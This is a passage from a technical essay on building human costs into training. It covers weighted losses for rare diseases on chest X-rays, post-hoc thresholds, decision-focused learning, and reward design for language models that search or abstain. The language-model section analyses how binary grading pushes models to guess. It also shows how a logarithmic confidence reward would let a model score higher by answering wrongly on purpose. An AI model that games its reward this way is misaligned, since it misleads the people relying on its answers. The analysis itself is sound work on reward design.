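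effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With equal weights this is the number of examples. *FOSSIL* (2025) uses it as the denominator in the variance of a weighted average loss, so a smaller effective sample means a noisier estimate of the loss that training tries to reduce. If a share π of the images has weight 99 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size as a share of the data is

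(1 + 98π)² / (1 + 9,800π).

For an enlarged heart, with π = 0.012, the average loss over the roughly 64,000 training images is about as precise as an average over 2,550 equally weighted images, which is 4.0 percent as many.

The training steps can also add noise. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares two methods with the same objective, weighting examples and showing them more often. Showing examples more often works better when each step uses only a small batch. Autor and colleagues used batches of 16 X-rays. At a frequency of 0.3 percent, only about one batch in 21 contains a case of pneumonia. In such a batch, the pneumonia image has more than six times the weight of the other 15 images combined. The network therefore takes many steps on batches without pneumonia before a single pneumonia image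 dominates a step.

The next table lists these quantities alongside the loss gaps. The reward for learning is the share of the loss that a weak test for the disease removes, relative to the share it removes under equal weights. This calculation treats each disease as a two-class problem.

| Class with extra weight | Share of images | Effective sample size | Relative reward for learning | Batches with a case | Loss gap |
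|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 5.5% | 2.2 | 5% | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 18% | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 2.4% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 32% | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 12.4% | 0.9 | 83% | 1.4% |

Infiltration has by far the largest effective sample and the smallest gap, as the variance account predicts. Among the other three diseases, however, the gap grows with the effective sample size, contrary to the account. The photographs don't fit it either, because cats have a larger gap than maple trees even though the effective sample is about 12 percent of the data for cats and 4 percent for maple trees.

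The incentive account fits these four points less well. By the measure in the table, the weights reduce the reward for learning only for infiltration, where weighted training did the least harm. The networks also had to tell the other classes apart, and weighting reduces the share of the loss that depends on those distinctions in all four settings, but it does so most for infiltration.

Ranking the diseases by the share of batches with a case comes closest to the right order, with only enlarged heart and collapsed lung swapped. However, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six, and the same ranking would follow from any explanation in which rarer diseases suffer more. The diseases also differ in how visible they are on an X-ray. If neither method taught the network much about infiltration, the gap between the methods would be small under any explanation. Four data points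 are too few to establish an explanation, though they can cast doubt on a simple version of one.

The effective sample size is also a rough guide to what a network can learn. Weighting didn't remove any pneumonia images, so both methods trained on the same 190 or so. Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem with rare events is their small number, not their small share of the sample. By his rule of thumb, 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be enough. His advice concerns models with few parameters. A network with millions can memorize 190 images, and with a weight of 99 on each, doing so greatly reduces the training loss.

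### The Gauss-Markov explanation

Autor and colleagues consider one statistical explanation, based on the Gauss-Markov theorem. If the errors in a linear regression are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ordinary least squares gives the most precise estimates of any linear unbiased method, so giving some observations more weight only adds noise. They agree that their findings are consistent with results of this kind. But they object that if this explanation were right, unweighted training should win even without any correction, and its uncorrected predictions did clearly worse than weighted training.

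The objection fails because the uncorrected predictions estimate a different quantity. Class weights change which prediction is best in classification, whereas weighted and unweighted linear regression estimate the same line. Suppose that a network correctly estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia at 10 percent. With weights of 99 and 1, its expected loss is 22.9 if it predicts 0.1 and 3.1 if it predicts 0.917, the best weighted prediction. The first loss is about seven times as large, even though the network has the same information in both cases.

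Autor and colleagues make the same point in their appendix, writing that the uncorrected comparison "conflates an issue of misspecified predictions with their underlying information content". A fair test of the variance account has to correct the unweighted predictions first, and unweighted training did better after that correction. The theorem is only an analogy here because it doesn't cover neural networks, but the results don't contradict it.

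### Weights that fade

Limited data doesn't always produce a gap between weighted training and ex post weighting. Suppose a model keeps a separate prediction for each of several groups of patients, and 10 of the 100 patients in one group are sick. Weighted training sets the prediction for that group to 0.917, and ex post weighting turns the unweighted prediction of 0.1 into the same number. The two methods agree however small the sample is. If every group contains a single patient, the model will predict 0 or 1 for each of them, whatever the weights are. A network large enough to fit every training image is close to this case.

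Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights on such networks fades during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of one class to the reverse. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks that had the same weights and differed only in their random starting points. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on these photographs.

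The constant shift helps explain why. When a network is confident and right, its cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−z), where z is the lead of the correct class's score over the other class's. A weight of 99 has the same effect on the loss as reducing that lead by 4.6. If the network can fit every training image, training keeps increasing the leads, so a reduction of 4.6 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the formal theory. Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect to losses that fall exponentially, as cross-entropy does, and show that weights keep their effect under losses that fall more slowly.

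Fading would make a network do worse than ex post weighting even if its features were just as good. If a network's weights have partly faded, its predictions shift too little. In the example above, a network that raised the score by 2.3 instead of 4.6 would predict 0.53 for the patient at 10 percent risk, and its expected loss would be 7.0 instead of 3.1.

We cannot distinguish this from poor learning in Autor and colleagues' comparison, because they corrected only the unweighted predictions. Caplin and colleagues recalibrated both sets of predictions in their two-class experiment, which may partly explain why their gap was so much smaller.

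Fading cannot be the whole explanation for the X-rays. Weighted training did better than the uncorrected predictions, which it would not have done if the weights had lost all effect. For pneumonia, the gap was also already present after the first epoch, when weights should have their greatest influence. Byrd and Lipton found that weights keep some of their effect when a network uses batch normalization (a rescaling of signals inside the network) or L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters). The X-ray networks used batch normalization.

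*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* suggests that Byrd and Lipton's result may explain why its cost weights helped inconsistently on text, images and health records. But some of its models were linear classifiers with an L2 penalty, so fading of the weights' effect is less likely to explain all of its results.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test the explanations with the same images and networks. The simplest test is to recalibrate the weighted predictions on separate data before comparing them. Another is to keep the features from weighted training, retrain only the final layer without weights, and then apply ex post weighting. If this closed the gap, weighted training would have learned features as good as those from unweighted training.

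| Change or measurement | Weaker incentive | A few heavy images | Fading weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the weighted predictions | Gap remains | Gap narrows | Gap closes |
| Weighted loss on training images | Higher with weighted training | No higher with weighted training | Near zero for both methods |
| Many more images, same number of steps | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
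| Many more steps, same images | Gap shrinks | Gap grows as networks memorize | Gap grows |

A researcher could test for noisy steps by showing the images of sick patients more often instead of giving them more weight. Dropping healthy patients would test whether the amount of data matters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a simplified setting in which only a model's final layer is retrained. There, dropping examples works as well as weighting when the data are plentiful relative to the model's parameters, but worse when they are scarce.

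The incentive and variance explanations differ most in how the gap should depend on how common the disease is. A researcher could build two collections of X-rays of the same size, one in which half of the patients have a collapsed lung and one in which 1 percent do, and train on both with weights of 99 to 1. The weights would halve the relative reward for learning in the balanced collection and double it in the other, so the gap should be larger in the balanced collection if weaker incentives cause it. But the effective sample would be 51 percent of the data in the balanced collection and only 4 percent in the other, so the gap should be larger where the disease is rare if a few heavily weighted images cause it.

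## When should human costs enter training, and when only the final decision?

Whichever explanation of the weighted networks' worse results is right, a hospital that adopts a classifier has to decide whether to build its costs into the loss or to train without them and apply them when it decides whom to treat. Statisticians and operations researchers have studied this choice for more than twenty years. Their answer depends mainly on whether the model is flexible enough to fit the truth.

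### Adjusting after training

To apply the costs afterward, the designer trains the model on a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy and checks on separate data that its probabilities are calibrated. For each patient, the hospital then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

With only two actions, this rule becomes a threshold. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia costs 99, treating a healthy patient costs 1, and right decisions cost nothing. If the probability of pneumonia is p, sending the patient home costs 99p on average and treating him costs 1 − p. The two costs are equal at

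p = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01,

which is the threshold used in the earlier examples. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any set of four costs. It equals A / (A + B), where A is the extra cost of treating a healthy patient instead of sending him home, and B is the extra cost of sending a sick patient home instead of treating him. In the earlier example, where the four outcomes were worth 10, 1, 0.8 and 0 to the hospital, A is 0.2 and B is 10, so the threshold is about 2 percent.

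Adding a constant to all four values doesn't change A or B, but it can greatly weaken the reward for learning in a utility-weighted loss. A designer who applies the costs after training therefore doesn't have to choose among loss functions that express the same preferences.

The hospital can also add an action without retraining the model. Suppose it buys a scanner that always gives the right diagnosis and costs 0.3 per patient. Scanning then has the lowest expected cost for every patient whose risk is between about 0.3 and 70 percent. With more than two classes there is no single threshold, but the hospital can still calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the action with the lowest.

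A low threshold makes calibration hard to check. The probabilities need to be right near the 1 percent threshold, and a model can be well calibrated on average but wrong there. If it gives a risk of 0.5 percent to patients of whom 2 percent are sick, the hospital will send home people it should treat. Among 1,000 test patients with a true risk of 1 percent, about 10 will be sick, but chance could make that number 4 or 16.

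### When the share of sick patients changes

Suppose the hospital takes a model trained on ChestX-ray14, where 1.27 percent of images show pneumonia, and uses it on a ward where 20 percent of patients have the disease. The model's probabilities will be too low. The class-weight formula, which Saerens and coauthors derived for this purpose, corrects them if each class's weight is its new share divided by its old one. If the model gives an image a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, the corrected probability is

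(0.1 × 0.20 / 0.0127) / (0.1 × 0.20 / 0.0127 + 0.9 × 0.80 / 0.9873) = 0.68.

The correction assumes that sick patients' X-rays look the same in both places, and that healthy patients' X-rays do too. If the ward's patients have more advanced pneumonia, the formula will be wrong and the designer will need new data.

Designers often use class weights to handle both rare classes and unequal costs, which can produce an unintended decision threshold. If the weights are inversely proportional to class frequency, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a risk equal to the share of sick patients in the training data. A hospital that trains this way on ChestX-ray14 and treats whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5 therefore treats patients whose risk exceeds 1.27 percent. This happens to be close to the right threshold for costs of 99 to 1.

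Elkan also proved a formula for rebalancing the training data so that an ordinary classifier, which picks the more likely class, makes the right decisions for given costs. For a threshold of 0.01, the designer divides the number of healthy patients by 99, which in ChestX-ray14 would leave about 1,100 of the roughly 110,700 images without pneumonia. Elkan argued, however, that such rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision tree methods produce, in which case the hospital would discard almost all of its images for little benefit.

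### Recovering probabilities from a weighted model

A hospital may already have a model that someone trained with weights. Autor and colleagues show how to recover the probabilities. For class weights, the designer divides each prediction by the weight of its class and rescales:

q(y) = (p(y) / w(y)) / (sum of p / w over all classes).

With weights of 99 and 1, a prediction of 0.917 for pneumonia becomes (0.917 / 99) / (0.917 / 99 + 0.083), or 0.10.

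When the loss also gives partial credit for some mistakes, the designer writes the hospital's values as a matrix, with a row for each call and a column for each class. She multiplies the predictions by the inverse of this matrix and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example with values of 10, 1, 0.8 and 0, the best prediction for a patient at 10 percent risk was 0.66, and this calculation recovers the original 0.10.

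The method fails if the matrix has no inverse. Suppose two diseases need the same treatment, and each call is worth the same to the hospital whichever of the two the patient has. The best prediction then depends only on their combined probability, so no formula can recover the probability of each disease from it. The designer can still estimate the risk of each disease from test data by counting how often it occurs among patients with similar predictions.

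When weighted predictions are high, small errors in them also cause large errors in the recovered probabilities. For example, a weighted prediction of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of 50 percent, and one of 0.995 to 67 percent. The formula can overcorrect if the effect of the weights has partly faded during training, so the designer should also check that the recovered probabilities are calibrated. If weighted training caused the model to learn less, the formula will not correct that.

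### One predictor for many objectives

If a model gave every patient's true probability of pneumonia, hospitals with different costs could all use it, each with its own threshold. Real models only approximate these probabilities. *Omnipredictors* (2021), by Gopalan and coauthors, is about when one trained predictor can still serve many objectives.

An omnipredictor is defined relative to a set of loss functions and a set of rival prediction rules, such as all linear scores. For every loss in the set, some function of the omnipredictor's output does almost as well as the best rival for that loss. This function depends on the loss but not on any further data. A hospital could then apply its own costs to the common predictor and know that it could gain very little by training one of the rival rules on those costs.

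Calibration isn't enough for this, since even a program that gives every image the average risk is calibrated. Gopalan and coauthors use a stronger property, multicalibration, which roughly requires that among patients with the same prediction, the remaining errors are unrelated to the scores of any rival rule. As *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts, they proved that efficient omniprediction is possible for all convex losses, provided the rival rules meet a basic condition on how easily an algorithm can learn them.

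*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) reaches the same goal with two weaker conditions, ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires that errors be unrelated to the rivals' scores across all patients taken together, but not necessarily among patients who receive the same prediction.

These results support training once and adjusting the decision afterward, but the guarantee is only relative to the predictors chosen for comparison. A predictor that roughly matches or beats every linear score may still do worse than a deep network trained with cost weights. The theorems also apply only to predictors that meet these conditions, which a network trained on cross-entropy may not.

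When the outcome is a number rather than a class, no single prediction is best for every objective. The mean is best for squared error, the median is best for absolute error, and a shop for which running out of stock is much worse than overstocking needs a high percentile of demand. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) therefore studies short descriptions of the whole distribution that are enough to choose a good prediction for each loss in a large family.

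### When the model is too simple

Adjusting for costs after training works only if the model has kept the information the decision needs, and a simple model can't keep everything. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients at a risk of 0.1 percent, 1,000 at 10 percent and 1,000 at 60 percent. It wants a rule nurses can apply from memory, so it uses a single cutoff on a severity score, which must put two of the three kinds of patient in the same group. As before, missing a case costs 99 and treating a healthy patient costs 1.

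| Where the rule divides patients | Ordinary loss | Loss with weights of 99 to 1 | Total cost of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10% and 60% | 0.358 | 2.54 | 2,299 |
| Between 0.1% and 10% | 0.434 | 2.27 | 1,399 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lower with the cutoff between 10 and 60 percent. The lower group then has an average risk of about 5 percent, so the clinic treats everyone, and the rule has no value. No adjustment can help, because the rule doesn't distinguish the patients at 0.1 percent from those at 10 percent. The weighted loss is lower with the cutoff between 0.1 and 10 percent. The clinic can then send 1,000 patients home, which cuts its costs by 39 percent.

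The aligned learning premise holds in this example. With two cutoffs, the rule could separate all three kinds of patient, and the clinic would make the same decisions under either loss.

### Training on the decision itself

Operations researchers often face decisions with many parts, such as choosing a delivery route when travel times are uncertain. In the usual method, which they call "predict, then optimize," a model predicts the times and another program finds the best route for those predictions. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the quality of the resulting decision.

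To see how the two can differ, suppose a driver must choose between routes that will actually take 30 and 35 minutes.

| Predicted times | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 and 32 | 18 | Second | 5 |
| 10 and 60 | 1,025 | First | 0 |

The far less accurate prediction leads to the better choice. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses a similar two-object example, which it credits to Mandi and coauthors.

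Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on the last column of the table, the cost of the chosen decision minus the cost of the best one. Like the hospital's payoff, this loss changes in steps, so gradient descent can't use it directly. They replaced it with a convex approximation. For two routes, the approximation is

the larger of 0 and (D − 2d),

where D is the true lead of the faster route and d is the predicted one. The true lead here is 5 minutes. A prediction of 33 and 32 minutes gives a lead of −1 and a penalty of 7. The penalty falls steadily as the predicted lead rises and reaches zero at 2.5 minutes. In experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found significant improvements, especially when the prediction model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters could match the truth.

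*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes the method in SAHELI, a five-year project in maternal and child health. A model predicts how each participant's engagement with the program will change, and a formula turns these predictions into an index used to decide who gets attention. Because every step is differentiable, the training software can calculate how each parameter affects the final result, which it estimates from past records.

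Decision-focused training takes a lot of computation when the best decision is hard to find, because the training program has to solve that problem repeatedly. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) calls these repeated solutions the core bottleneck and offers a faster method for certain problems.

The stakes also affect which data a designer should collect. Liu (2026) argues in *Decision-Focused Learning* that collecting data where predictions are most uncertain doesn't suit this approach. For example, a hospital that acts on any risk above 1 percent gains little from more images of patients near 50 percent risk, even though the model is least certain about them.

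### What a correct model changes

Training on the decision can waste information, even though it seems more direct. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the methods for decisions whose cost is linear in the decision, such as whether to treat a patient or send him home. Treating gains 99 if the patient is sick and loses 1 if he is healthy, so the hospital only needs to know whether the expected gain, 100p − 1, is above zero.

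Their simplest example has a single measurement x, evenly spread between −1 and 1. The benefit of acting is x plus random noise, so the right policy is to act whenever x is above zero. The model has the correct form, but the point where the benefit crosses zero is unknown. The plug-in method estimates that point from the average size of all past outcomes. The integrated method picks the cutoff that would have given the best results on past cases.

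Regret is the average loss compared with the best policy. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n for the plug-in method and to 1/n^(2/3) for the integrated one, where n is the number of cases. Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as much data with the plug-in method and about 32 times as much with the integrated method. The integrated method loses information because all cutoffs between the same two neighboring cases score equally on the training data.

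In general, the rates depend on how often two decisions are nearly tied. If a number α is larger when near ties are rarer, the bounds on regret fall roughly as

1/n^((1+α)/2) for the plug-in method and 1/n^((1+α)/(2+α)) for the integrated one.

The example has α = 1. These results require a correct model. If the model is misspecified, the integrated method still approaches the best policy the model can express, but the plug-in method may not.

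Hu and colleagues then tested both methods on finding the shortest path across a five-by-five grid. They used Elmachtoub and Grigas's approximation to integrated training because the exact version was too hard to compute, but their own theorems don't cover that approximation.

| Prediction model | Better method | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with all the right terms | Plug-in | Regret approaches zero |
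| Linear, with terms missing | Integrated | Regret can remain high |
| Flexible (kernel regression) | Plug-in | Almost as good as with the right terms |

Of the three models, the flexible one is the closest to a deep network, and the plug-in method did better with it. Hu and colleagues also note that the approximation is guaranteed to lead to the best decisions only when the model is correct, and in that case they expect the plug-in method to do better.

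Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a similar reversal for nonlinear costs. Suppose a shop loses $99 for each item it runs short and $1 for each unsold item, so it should order the 99th percentile of demand. It could fit a normal distribution to past demand and order the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, or it could choose the order that would have lost the least over past days, roughly the 99th percentile of the sample.

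If demand is normally distributed, fitting a normal distribution takes only about a quarter as much data to reach the same average loss, because it uses every day's sales, not just those from the busiest days. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that, with a correct model and enough data, estimating first improves the whole distribution of regret, not just its average.

Now suppose demand has a mean of 100 and follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The shop that assumes a normal distribution will settle on an order of about 333, when the best order is about 461. Its costs will stay 29 percent above the minimum no matter how many days it observes.

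No real model is exactly correct, so the better method depends on how wrong the model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that estimating first can make very large regrets less likely when the model is nearly correct, while the integrated method does better when the model is far enough off. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) adds that some errors in the model barely affect the decision. The shop, for instance, can be quite wrong about its quietest days and still decide well if it has the 99th percentile right.

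### Recent experiments and mixed methods

*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) tested this on the problem of choosing connections in a network. As the true relation between the inputs and the costs became more complicated, going from a polynomial of degree 2 to degree 8, regret rose substantially for models trained on squared error. Regret rose less up to degree 6 for models trained on the decision, but they also did noticeably worse at degree 8.

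At degree 4, decision-focused training already did better than estimating first with 128 training examples, so small samples don't always favor estimating first. If the model is too simple, the errors that more data can't remove can matter more than the extra noise from training on the decision.

Some researchers train on both the prediction loss and the decision loss. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) blends the two because the decision loss is flat where the prediction loss is curved. In *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize*, Wen et al. (2025) tested two real trading problems and recommend training on squared error before switching to the decision loss. This warm-up helped most when the predictions also determined which decisions were feasible. Both methods use the prediction loss where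 the decision loss provides no incentive to learn, the same problem that Autor and colleagues see in weighted training.

Weighted training is a milder change than decision-focused learning. A weighted cross-entropy loss still rewards accurate probabilities, and a flexible model with unlimited data would learn the same probabilities with or without weights. The theorems about integrated methods therefore apply to weighted training only by analogy, but they fit the X-ray and photograph results, in which large networks did better when the weights were applied after training.

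A designer can also use the stakes to choose among proper losses. Any proper loss is equivalent to a mixture of the losses of many decision makers with different thresholds, and the proper loss's curvature at p sets the weight on the decision maker with threshold p. Cross-entropy gives some weight to every threshold. Autor and colleagues cite Hummel and McAfee (2017), who considered how to choose a proper loss for predicting clicks on online ads, given the economics of the auctions that use the predictions. Suppose a platform shows the ad whose bid times predicted click rate is highest. If one ad bids $1 and its strongest rival is worth 2 cents per showing, an error in the first ad's predicted rate costs the platform nothing unless it moves the rate across 2 percent.

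With only two classes, whether the hospital uses costs at all may matter more than the stage at which they enter. Vanderschueren and coauthors reached this conclusion in 2022 after an empirical comparison of cost-sensitive methods.

Similarly, Autor and colleagues cite several fairness papers in which it works better to train a predictor without constraints and then adjust the decisions to balance outcomes across groups. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead builds fairness into training.

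### Choosing a method

The answer depends most on the model's capacity. A large network that can represent the risk of every kind of patient has little need to trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, so the hospital should usually apply its costs only at the final decision. A short checklist or a shallow decision tree has to group unlike patients, so the hospital should use its costs during training to help decide which ones to group. Hu and colleagues make the same point about shallow trees, which people may prefer because the steps to each answer are easy to follow.

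When a flexible model is trained to detect a rare disease, heavy weights make training depend on a few images, which favors adjusting the decision after training instead. But a hospital with few cases will also struggle to check calibration near a threshold of 1 percent. If it can't trust the probabilities there, it may do better to choose the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on separate data.

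When costs change or differ between users, it is easier to account for them in the final decision than in training. If a drug shortage reduces the cost ratio from 99 to 20, the hospital only has to raise its threshold from 1 percent to 4.8 percent. A model trained with the old cost weights would have to be retrained, or its outputs corrected with the recovery formula. This advantage disappears when costs are stable, but stability alone doesn't make weighted training better.

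Finally, adjusting afterward requires probabilities, or at least the averages that determine the best decision. If a program returns only a class or an uncalibrated score, the designer first has to estimate how often each class occurs at each output. For some decisions, the probabilities are harder to learn than the decision itself. Hu and colleagues give the example of nonlinear costs that depend on many uncertain quantities at once. The plug-in method would need the whole joint distribution of those quantities, so training directly on the decision may be more practical.

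A designer who is unsure can train one model with the human costs and one without, recalibrate both, and compare the costs of their decisions on new patients, provided that enough of those patients are sick.

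## Do the results extend to language models that decide how much to find out?

A classifier learns only during training and then runs the same calculations on every X-ray, so unlike a radiologist, it never chooses how long to look at each one. Language models also learn from gradient steps during training, but many can gather more information while they work on a question. They can search the web, ask the user what she meant, test code, or write out more reasoning before they answer. Each step takes time and money, and the model's own output determines when it stops. Only this gathering of information during use, not the learning during training, is literally an agent's choice of how much to find out.

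A model can sometimes look up facts it failed to learn in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training leaves gaps wherever facts follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A search tool could fill these gaps if the model's rewards give it a reason to search.

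Unlike a classifier, a language model can read its payment rule, because a designer can state the price of a search in the prompt. But the model may not respond to that price as a hired expert would.

### Rewards for answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward is p. For a yes-or-no question, p is the larger of the two probabilities, so this reward is the V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model reports its confidence honestly. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0, as does "I don't know."

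Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A search tool doesn't remove the problem, because a model whose search fails still does best to guess. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer would earn 1, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t). A model that answers then expects

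p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t.

Some researchers have trained models to say when they don't know an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" across several models and datasets. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

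Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with its answer. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, the penalty in the quadratic scoring rule. For an answer that is correct with probability p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it reports q = p, and is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results and show that they hold for other bounded proper scoring rules, with suitable scaling.

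The logarithmic rule has no such limit, and it can reward deliberate mistakes. If it replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly reported 50 percent confidence in an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. A model that gave an answer it knew to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, would get 0. A model would therefore get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues warn of a similar danger in two earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

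The expected gain from a search also differs between these rewards. In one example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, and a search will move that probability to 0.1 or 0.9. In another, the question is open, such as someone's birthday, and the model has one candidate date with a probability of 0.5. A search will move that probability to 0.1 or 0.9, but it won't turn up another date. The table shows the expected gain from each search.

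| Reward | Yes-or-no question | One candidate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, −1 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Rewards in the last two rows range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the first, so the yes-or-no column exaggerates their advantage. Rescaling would not change the zero in the first row, though. A model that earns 1 for a correct date and loses nothing for a wrong one will state its candidate whatever the search finds, so it has no reason to check. Checking has value if the model can gain by withholding a doubtful answer or giving it with low confidence. But the penalty has to suit the test. With a confidence target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and neither search has any value because neither can raise the probability above 0.9, where answering only breaks even.

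### What the confidence reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs per question and removed one or both of the necessary ones from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence. They then tested it on other HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

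| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness minus the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

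Training on correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while the confidence reward improved it. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The change in reward therefore mattered much more than the change in prompt. The model trained with the confidence reward still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

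There is less evidence that the model found out more about the questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same under both rewards. It wrote 249 tokens (pieces of words) per question instead of 92, but in much of the extra text it analyzed an answer it had already given. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and was right almost as often.

It did become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent, the level of chance, under the correctness reward. But a separate classifier that read the correctness-trained model's answers reached 66 percent, so the answers already contained most of that information. The model also had no search tool, so it could gather information only by reasoning for longer.

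*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward, and also draws on the confidence that a model expresses in the course of its reasoning.

### When each search has a price

A reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to save on searches. If each search costs c, in the same units as the score, the model should search again when

(expected score after one more search) − (expected score now) > c.

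Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly from memory. It can also query a database that works with probability 0.8. A working database returns a useful page half the time, and a useful page raises the chance of a correct answer to 95 percent. A broken database returns only useless pages. The first search therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.22. Each useless page makes it more likely that the database is broken, so the next search is worth less.

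| Useless pages so far | Probability that the database works | Expected gain from another search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.031 |

With a search penalty of 0.05, the model should give up after five useless pages and answer from memory. With a penalty of 0.10, it should give up after three. With no penalty, it should never give up before a deadline, because the expected gain from searching never reaches zero.

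Looking one step ahead is enough here because the gain only falls, but it isn't enough when a question needs two facts. If the first search finds the name of a band and the second finds the year it was founded, the first search alone may not raise the score. The model then has to compare the price of both searches with their combined gain.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) states the one-step condition for tools with different prices as a minimum gain per unit of cost. It adds that a model can't decide whether to continue from the quality of its current information alone. A model that is 70 percent sure should search again if a cheap search is likely to settle the question, and stop if nothing available will help.

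The same reasoning applies when a model writes several answers and keeps the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this as a version of Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes. The model should stop at the first answer whose quality passes a threshold. This threshold is the quality level at which the average amount a new answer would exceed it by, counting answers that fall short as zero, equals the cost of writing one. If quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and each answer costs 0.02 on the same scale, the threshold is 0.8 and the model needs five attempts on average.

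A model can also ask a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets out a theory in which a model that cannot proceed without some piece of information should search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. Searching may still be worthwhile while the person is busy, since a success saves both the fee for an answer and the remaining wait. If the fee is 1 and the expected wait costs 0.5, a search with a 10 percent chance of success is worth 0.15. When the fee is small, the model should ask immediately and search while it waits.

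### Too much searching, or too little?

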